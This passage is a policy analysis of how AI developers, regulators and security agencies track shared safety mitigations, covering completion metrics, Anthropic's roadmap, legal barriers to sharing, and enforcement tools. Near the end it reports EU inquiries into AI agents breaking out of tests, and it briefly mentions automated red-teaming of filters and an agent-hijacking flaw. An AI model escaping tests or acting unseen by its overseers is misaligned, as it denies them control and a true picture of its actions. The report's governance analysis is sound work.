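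The share of actions completed can also mislead. A developer might have closed nine of its ten actions for isolating its model weights, but not yet removed the standing access of the cloud company's administrators. The register would show "90% complete", but a thief with one administrator's password could still copy the weights, so the risk may be the same as before the work began.

The case of three developers with equivalent weights is a milder example. If A and B finish their security work and C, the careless one, does nothing, two-thirds of the developers are done, but risk has fallen by only about a quarter of what the participants wanted.

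A few reporting rules prevent most of this:

1. If every part of a mitigation is necessary, the whole is open until the last part closes. If two barriers back each other up, report each one separately and say that either is enough.
2. Next to any percentage, list the unfinished actions and the estimated risk with and without them.
3. Keep the original date, wording and closure criterion of each action, and count the changes.
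4. Put abandoned and inapplicable actions on their own lines, so that nobody can raise the completion rate by dropping the hard ones.
5. Show who graded each action and when.

The Defense Department already applies something like the first two rules to its contractors. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a company at the second level must meet 110 security requirements. A company that scores at least 80% of the maximum can get a conditional status, but it cannot postpone the most heavily weighted requirements, and the status expires if it doesn't complete the rest within 180 days.

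### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's published Frontier Safety Roadmap is close to a status register for the company's own safety work. It lists goals with target dates and includes a log of changes and an archive of old wording. The table shows the record as it stood on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026). The last column, which is not part of Anthropic's record, applies the four categories from the warning channel.

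| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's record | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Achieved | Activity |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Achieved | Output |
| Study a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Output |
| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full | Output, with some testing |
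| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Achieved | Output |
| Check that training follows the principles for Claude, its AI model | 1 October 2026 | Retired | Mixed |
| Automate the search for ways around its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Achieved early | Tested effectiveness |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open | – |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open | – |
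| Make a large set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added | – |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October | – |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October | – |

On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved its first two goals. Both were easy to achieve. The moonshot goal required the company to choose one to three projects, begin them, and set further goals, so starting work counted as an achievement. The data goal required a report, which staff finished on 29 March. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. In May it announced that it wouldn't, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. This fulfilled the promise but gave outsiders no date by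 which the company's data practices should improve.

The study of a secure research environment was harder to grade. In May, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put more people on general security improvements, which it expected to do more good. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls needed, but had not focused on matching physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) marks the project "Completed September 30, 2026". Someone who read only that line would miss the delay and the omission, which Anthropic discloses a few paragraphs away.

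The goal on Claude's principles shows why a register needs a status between success and failure. Anthropic kept the public document up to date and ran the assessments it had planned, but admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the principles because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which may be a good reason to stop. The status "Retired" covers all of this, but a label such as "partly met, remainder dropped" would have been clearer.

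The best entry is the automated search for ways around the filters on biological weapons. In February, Anthropic wrote that a report would test whether the system's findings were more substantial overall than those of the outsiders the company pays to find such flaws. Anthropic then compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

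This is evidence that the search works, but whether the filters have become harder to defeat depends on what Anthropic does with the flaws it finds. The company also judged its own result, and in October it was still planning to publish a detailed account.

Anthropic itself graded every goal in the table. Its safety policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and states that the company will grade its own progress against them. The company must also discuss changes and missed goals in its regular Risk Reports. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted copy of the Roadmap, so people inside can check more than the public can. As thezvi complained of the wider policy, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. The same objection applies to a company that sets its own goals and marks them complete.

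Outside review can change the evidence as well as the grade. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and thought it would probably disagree with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR took them into account in an updated review. A similar review of the Roadmap could cover only the two or three most important goals, which would take much less work than auditing all of them.

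### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, but did not create a way to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to provide that monitoring for the 16 companies that had signed by 2024.

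The commitments were divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which required 480 scoring decisions. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers made each decision independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first group. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, which was scored on cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with two points out of three. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The individual companies' scores average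 16.7%, so the abstract is right.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a company could score zero even if it protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, and some of the 16 companies barely develop their own models. The average is therefore much better evidence that companies published little than that their security was bad. The lack of published information is still a problem for a partner or minister deciding whether to rely on the promise.

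The indicators on sharing information show how far apart activity and results can be.

| Indicator | Share of companies credited |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 43.8% |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 12.5% |

Every company got the first point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the last point, because they had agreements that let the Institute examine their models. A tracker with the single criterion "joined an information-sharing body" would have shown every company as complete.

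High scores can also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. The average among the eight that made them was 84%, which is still good. Vague wording was also a problem. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited useful steps and did not subtract points for conduct that worked against them.

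They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient, and that companies publish a progress report, for example six months after signing. For the White House accord of September 2026, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. There does not seem to be an official record of which companies have complied. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated in February 2025, to add signatories.

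Independent groups have done some of this tracking. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Some of these companies may have published more since.

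The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did more than count documents in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In February 2025 it reported that most of the companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. That finding is nearly two years old and should not be taken as any company's current status. Anthropic publishes an account of how it meets its pledges. Under several headings, including the one for Seoul, it cites a certificate for its AI management system. The certificate is outside evidence about the company's procedures, but not about how safe a particular model is.

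A tracker should also keep a record of companies' earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". If a tracker compares each company only with its latest framework, a company can improve its record by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that companies' newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, which leaves outsiders little to assess.

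### Should the public see it?

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all of this, because a public register showing that Developer C's access controls are four months overdue would show a hostile state which weakness to target. Anthropic redacts its Roadmap partly for this reason, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. But they also found that, for each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. A company can safely report that its access controls passed an outside team's test in March without describing the controls.

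Failures are harder to report publicly. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and a shared register could use a similar delay. The other participants would see an overdue action immediately, in confidence, and the public would see it after 90 days or once the owner had completed it. A new secure cluster can take more than 90 days to build, so the coordinator might sometimes need to extend the delay. It should publish how many extensions it has granted.

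The other objection is that public grading rewards easy goals. Anyone who expects a newspaper to count their missed goals will be tempted to promise a report rather than a result. Anthropic's early goals look a little like this, though the company stated its confidence in advance. It was "highly confident" of finishing the data report but had only "moderate confidence" in the automated search for flaws, so readers can give it more credit for the search. Participants in a shared mitigation could also state their confidence in advance. They could let the organisations that depend on an action help choose its closure criterion, since those organisations gain nothing from making it easy.

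## Sharing register entries between companies, regulators and security agencies

Although a spreadsheet shared by all seven organisations would be the simplest way to keep the joint entry on stolen weights, a spy at any one of them could use it to look up which developer was behind on its access controls and which flaws the chip designer had not repaired.

Sharing the spreadsheet could cause harm even if every participant is honest. Developer A might learn when C planned to train its next model. The security agency's note on a hostile state's methods could show that state how the agency found out. If someone stole C's weights, its customers' lawyers could use the spreadsheet to show that C had known about the weakness since March. Participants who expect any of this will write vague entries or leave them out.

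### Competition law

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. They may talk to each other, but a court can treat an exchange of business plans as evidence of such an agreement, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material, such as malware signatures, and not prices, output or strategy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI. Model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble the material in the statement, whereas release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much closer to what competitors must decide separately. The entry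 "C's access controls are due on 31 July" is therefore probably safe, but "C will launch its next model in August, when the controls are ready" is risky because it includes a release date, which the other participants don't need to know.

Companies and officials disagree about whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

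Others think uncertainty about antitrust law alone can discourage companies from collaborating. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a debate on whether existing law was enough.

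Much of the antitrust dispute concerns agreements to slow AI development, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns could look like agreements to restrict output. Companies sharing a register of security work would need to agree to much less. They could describe their plan to the US Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department gave one to CyberPoint, a security company, for a threat-sharing platform. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive. It also has no force in the EU or the UK, which have their own competition laws.

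### Lawsuits and regulators

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and calling a document confidential does not usually prevent this. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, a judge ordered the bank to give its customers' lawyers an outside firm's report on the breach. The bank argued that the report was legal work, but the judge found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, and a joint register would have at least as many readers.

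The rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent, but they don't protect a company that had recorded the fault before the accident and not fixed it.

The main American law on sharing this kind of information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of attacks and security flaws, and "defensive measures" against them. As Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains, a company that shares either kind of information as the Act requires is protected from liability, competition law and regulatory enforcement. Receiving a warning under the Act does not create a duty to act on it. The protection covers only the sharing, so a customer can still sue over careless security.

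The table applies the Act and the competition rules to five possible register entries. Courts have said little about the Act, so parts of the middle column are guesses.

| Possible entry | Does the 2015 Act cover it? | Competition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using a flaw in the chip's encryption feature | Yes | Low |
| A particular setting blocks the attack | Yes | Low |
| Developer C's access controls are four months overdue | Doubtful | Low |
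| A model gives useful advice on making a pathogen more infectious | Probably not, as the danger is not to a computer system | Low |
| Developer C will hold back its next model until August | No | High |

The Act was written for warnings about attacks, so it is poorly suited to sharing the status of a mitigation. It is also close to expiring. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress let it lapse twice in the year before September 2026 and has now extended it only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the defence bill would renew it until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal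 include a provision on speech. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a register that will run until the end of 2028 can't rely on the Act alone. The participants should put confidentiality and permitted uses into a contract, which will at least bind them.

The Trump administration has been more sympathetic to the victims of AI-driven attacks than to the companies that build the models. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the administration's AI task force urged regulators not to punish companies if AI had overwhelmed their reasonable defences. But FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that the Treasury secretary told Congress the best safeguard was to hold developers responsible for what they build. If a state steals a developer's model weights,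 the developer is both a victim and a builder, so it should not count on leniency.

### Public records requests

Journalists, competitors and foreign citizens can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold classified records, trade secrets and commercial information that a company keeps private. They must also withhold whatever a company gave them under the 2015 Act. Agencies could probably withhold most of a developer's detailed entries, but an official has to decide this for each request, and a court can overrule the decision.

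Disclosure rules for the same register entry differ depending on who holds it. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so British freedom-of-information law applies to it. The department can refuse to release commercially damaging information only if the public interest favours secrecy. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that contains the National Cyber Security Centre, is exempt from that law. The Frontier Model Forum is a private body and has no duty to answer requests.

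This gives companies a reason to let officials inspect evidence without taking copies, which keeps it out of government files. Withholding copies is sensible for a map of a data centre's defences, but harder to defend when the evidence shows that a developer has failed the same test three times.

### Classified intelligence

To receive classified US information, an engineer at a company must have a security clearance and a need to know. The company needs a separate clearance to store the material, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company's clearance. Ordinary clearances are only for US citizens, which excludes many people who work at AI companies.

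Intelligence agencies often write a report in two parts, with the secrets above a line and a version for wider use below it. Suppose an agency has intercepted a message showing that a hostile state gets into a chip through its debugging port. The message and the name of the state go above the line, and the instruction "Disable the debugging port on these models by Friday" goes below it. An engineer without a clearance can follow the instruction, but her manager may refuse to shut down a cluster for a day without knowing why. At least one person with both a clearance and the authority to approve the shutdown should read the upper part.

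In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre where people from different organisations can combine what they know. This could speed up discussion between them, but the staff would still need clearances, and someone would still have to write an unclassified version of the information for the engineers.

### A register in three layers

Participants can greatly reduce these problems by splitting each entry into parts and restricting who can see each one. Everyone needs to know who owns an action, when it is due and whether it is finished. Only the owner needs to know exactly how the work is going, and only an independent verifier needs to see the evidence.

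The table continues Developer C's imaginary entry on isolating its model weights. In this example, the outside team removed the dummy file on the ninth day of its test.

| Layer | Who can see it | Contents in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared line | A few named people at all seven organisations | W-5. Owner: Developer C, Head of Security. Original date: 31 July. Status: overdue, test failed on 9 July, next test in October. To close: an outside team fails to remove a dummy file in four weeks |
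| Details | Developer C | The backup service that still has standing access, the staff working on it, the cost, the cloud contract, the model launch that is waiting for it |
| Evidence | The verifier, at C's offices | Logs, and the outside team's account of how it copied the file |

The coordinator sees only the shared line, but can tell from it that the mitigation as a whole is still open and that most of the planned reduction in the chance of a theft has not happened. If A and B have both closed their actions after waiting for the same security clearances, the clearances are probably not C's main problem. The coordinator can also see that C failed the test, rather than just being late with the paperwork.

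It cannot tell whether C needs another week or another year, or whether A and B have the same weakness. The verifier might be able to, if it has tested all three. It could then tell every developer to check its backup accounts, without saying where it found the problem. A and B may guess, since they know C failed, but the warning is the kind of technical information that competition authorities accept.

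Using one verifier makes such patterns easier to notice, but it also means one organisation knows everybody's weaknesses. The verifier should therefore read the evidence on the owner's premises and take away only a signed result. C could also give the coordinator a cryptographic hash of its detailed record, a short string that would no longer match if anyone edited the record. In a later dispute, the verifier could use the hash to check that C had not changed the record.

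Even with layers, a spy with access to the shared line learns that C is the weakest, and a court can order C to produce its details. If the verifier is careless or too friendly with C, the coordinator can't easily tell.

### The channels that exist

No existing channel is a joint register of this kind, but several carry parts of one.

| Channel | What it carries | What a register would still need |
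|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, between member developers | Owners, dates and independent checks |
| Sector information-sharing centres | Threat warnings between companies in one industry, such as banking | AI developers' own mitigations |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws that AI has found, and their repairs | Actions other than repairing software |
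| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | Access to models, and test results | A view across several developers |

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all of its members had signed its information-sharing agreement. In a report on safety frameworks, the Forum lists responsible-disclosure forums among the ways developers exchange information, and describes the exchange as voluntary. The number of warnings members have sent, or how many led to a repair, has not been made public.

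American industries have run information-sharing and analysis centres since the late 1990s. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one dedicated to AI, but it does not seem to be operating yet. In August 2026, a group of over 120 technology organisations convened by Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected, and publish lessons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The group was still asking for suggestions on the rules when it announced the proposal. One security director told the magazine that an AI agent's misuse of access has no patch and no vulnerability identifier. Ordinary software flaws usually get a public identifier, so a register that covers agents would have to issue its own.

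The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agency run it to check reports of flaws, remove duplicates and decide which repairs are most urgent. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected it to help somewhat in choosing what to fix first. A lawyer quoted by Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws there.

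The institutes' agreements have produced the clearest public example of a report that led to a repair. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company had an incentive to choose a success, but its account at least connects a finding to an owner, a repair and a date.

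The government may soon ask for more reporting. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), officials discussed in November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they protect model weights and to recertify this at least every 90 days. The bill is not law, and it would give this information to the Pentagon but not to the other participants in a shared mitigation.

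### Few companies contribute, and few reports lead anywhere

The best evidence on participation comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's free system for exchanging threat data under the 2015 Act. Nextgov reported in June 2018 that about 190 outside organisations received data from it but only six contributed any. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency that had contributed heavily stopped using the system.

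These numbers understate how much companies share, because many prefer to share through their industry's own centre or by phoning someone they trust. Counting indicators also gives a worthless internet address the same weight as a warning that prevents an attack. Still, most recipients shared nothing in return, even though the Act protected contributors throughout. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, as the industry groups lobbying Congress argue, but it is clearly not enough. A register should at least limit access to organisations that contribute.

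Shared reports can also fail to prompt action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing AI risks, including the information that developers provide to help others defend themselves. It finds that documentation is inconsistent, and cites studies showing that developers were especially likely to leave out a model's limitations and test results. It also cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or corrective action.

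The word "observable" matters here because a company may fix a problem without telling the people who keep a public database. But another company with the same problem doesn't benefit from the fix unless it hears about it. Ziosi and colleagues mention several possible remedies, such as requiring reports to include the status of the fix, and warn that more reports could overwhelm regulators.

Each report on a shared register entry could stay open until someone links it to an action with an owner or records why no action is necessary. The coordinator could group duplicates under one action, so that fifty reports of the same flaw don't create fifty tasks.

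### Hiding failures from the public

Confidential sharing can also protect companies from embarrassment they deserve. The White House declined to name the participating companies when it launched Gold Eagle (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's waiver, arguing that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules in private. Cohere competes with those companies, but his objection could still be right.

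Aviation provides some evidence for both confidentiality and disclosure. Pilots and controllers report mistakes through confidential programmes partly because the reports generally won't be used to punish them, and without that promise the authorities would probably hear about fewer near misses. But some of the records investigators reviewed after the 2025 collision near Washington were voluntary safety reports, and the people who flew over the city every day had no easy way to find out about them and demand a change.

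The better compromise is to keep the details of a weakness secret but publish the overall record. California will do something similar from January 2027, when its emergency services office must start publishing an annual summary of the serious AI incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. A joint register could publish its participants' names and, once a year, the number of tests failed, deadlines extended and risks accepted. With only three developers, some readers will guess who failed, so these figures would need a delay too. If the summary showed nine failed security tests and no postponed models, a legislator could ask all three chief executives why the failures hadn't delayed a release.

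## Acting when another organisation does not deliver

When an engineer inside a company misses a deadline, the risk owner can take the problem to the chief executive, who can move staff, find money or change the plan. When Developer C's access controls are overdue, Developer A's chief executive can ask C's to act, but if C still refuses, neither chief executive has a superior who can settle the matter. A lead organisation usually cannot compel C either.

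The participants should agree in advance what steps to take if an organisation misses a deadline, and in what order, because a company that is already late will probably dispute any penalty it hasn't accepted.

### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | Who can use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the delay | Whoever keeps the register | The late party doesn't mind the embarrassment, or an attacker reads the notice |
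| Require a reasoned refusal | A coordinator, if the participants have promised to answer | The reasons are too vague to test |
| Invoke a contract | Anyone who has one with the late party | Paying the penalty is cheaper than doing the work |
| Hold back one's own release | A company with something to release | Rivals carry on |
| Accept the remaining risk formally | Someone with authority over it, for their own organisation | They renew the acceptance out of habit, or accept harm that falls on others |
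| Call in a regulator | Anyone can complain, but only the regulator can compel | The case takes too long, or the law doesn't cover the problem |

US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing, and requires reasons for any refusal. A coordinator could ask a company for the same kind of answer within ten days. The coordinator should also ask what the company will do in the meantime, because it may have an adequate substitute even if its reasons for refusing are poor.

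Contracts often set penalties too low. Suppose A pays its cloud company $20 million a month and gets a 10% credit for every month that the isolated cluster is late, so the cloud company loses $2 million for each month of delay. If it can earn $5 million a month by keeping the same engineers on other work, it will give A the credit and leave the cluster unfinished. A should base the penalty on what the cloud company gains from delay, not on the size of the bill.

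Formal acceptance comes before the regulator on the list because a regulator may take months to act, and the risk exists in the meantime. But a company can accept only its own exposure. If thieves might use C's model to attack hospitals, C's chief executive has no right to accept that risk for the hospitals, and can only record that he knew about it and decided to continue.

The participants don't have to try every step in turn. They should call the security agency and the regulator on the first day if someone is already exploiting the weakness.

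### What deadlines did for software repairs

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order other federal agencies to repair their software, so its record is a good test of binding deadlines. In November 2021 it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 and began a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a public identifier and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. Agencies normally had two weeks to repair a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. They had to stop using any product that could not be fixed.

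CISA reported in September 2023 that agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal civilian agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to meet the catalogue's deadlines. But organisations of all kinds repaired listed flaws in a median of 174 days, compared with 621 for unlisted ones. Most had no duty to follow the directive, so much of this difference must have another cause, probably that attackers were using the listed flaws. The gap between federal agencies and other organisations is better evidence that the deadlines helped, though CISA also scanned agencies' systems and gave them other support.

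According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the directive required the agencies to report the status of listed flaws but did not penalise those that missed deadlines. The agencies improved anyway, but they all answered to the president, whereas three AI developers have no common superior.

The directive applied only to federal civilian agencies, and CISA (2021) could only recommend that businesses and local governments repair the same flaws. CyberScoop reports that, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, organisations in general had fully repaired only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, with a median time of 43 days.

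In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the directive with Directive 26-04, partly because AI tools are helping attackers find and exploit flaws faster. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* lists the four criteria that now determine the deadline: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days. They must also check whether someone broke in before the fix, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

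Accounts differ on how many criteria a flaw must meet to count among the worst. ExecutiveGov describes cases that meet all four, whereas Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three are enough. When CISA tried the method on one agency's flaws, 1% needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could make repairs within three days.

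Nobody can yet say whether he is right, because the new deadlines do not become binding until 7 December 2026. Agencies have had some practice with short deadlines. On a Tuesday in October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that they had until Thursday to repair flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

The new CISA directive affects some companies indirectly. It does not apply to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with contractors that run or support agency systems (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company that wants government customers will have to follow these rules for the services it offers them, but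 not necessarily for the cluster where it keeps a developer's weights.

Organisations that share an AI mitigation could borrow the idea of reserving very short deadlines for a few urgent actions. But a listed flaw has a known remedy that one organisation can usually apply, while an isolated cluster takes months to build and depends on several firms. A three-day deadline would suit shutting off a compromised account, but not finishing the cluster.

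In January 2026 CISA retired ten emergency directives, some of them because directive 22-01 now covered their requirements, according to HSToday. Five months later it revoked 22-01. If a coordinator closes an action because a rule covers it, the register should record which rule, so that someone checks the action again when the rule changes.

### What regulators can do to an AI developer

The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI developers, but before August 2026 it had to rely on their goodwill. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

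The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission first used its investigative powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. It can fine a provider solely for replying with incorrect or misleading information.

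The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates their replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission has had enforcement powers for four months and has asked questions about the incidents, but it has not ordered either company to change anything.

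It may also face a legal dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it. How soon they must first report a serious incident depends on the harm.

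| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Virkkunen told ECO that companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their agents had been doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

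American states have their own rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a first offence, a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million in New York. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds independent audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own compliance.

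All these deadlines start from an incident, so a late mitigation doesn't trigger any of them. C's access controls could be four months overdue without triggering a report to anybody. The Commission could still ask about them under C's general duty to protect its model, but someone would first have to tell it about the delay.

These laws also bind each company only for its own part. Suppose A, B and C hold equivalent weights, protect them well enough to satisfy every regulator, and each have an independent 5% chance of a theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is still 14.3%, even though no company has broken a rule. The Commission could reduce this joint risk by demanding more from all three, which makes it the most useful regulator for this purpose. But no law makes the Commission responsible for the joint risk, and Virkkunen said it lacked an overall picture even of past incidents.

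### Holding back one's own release

A company can decide, without a regulator's permission, not to train or release a model until a missing protection is in place. This guarantees that its own model won't add to the danger in the meantime. Whether the pause also puts pressure on the late party depends on who loses money from it.

Suppose A holds back a model until its cloud company finishes the isolated cluster. The cloud company would earn $4 million a week from running the model, and finishing the cluster quickly would cost it $10 million. It will do the work once it expects the hold to last more than two and a half weeks otherwise. But if A loses $30 million a week during the hold, paying the $10 million itself would be much cheaper than waiting.

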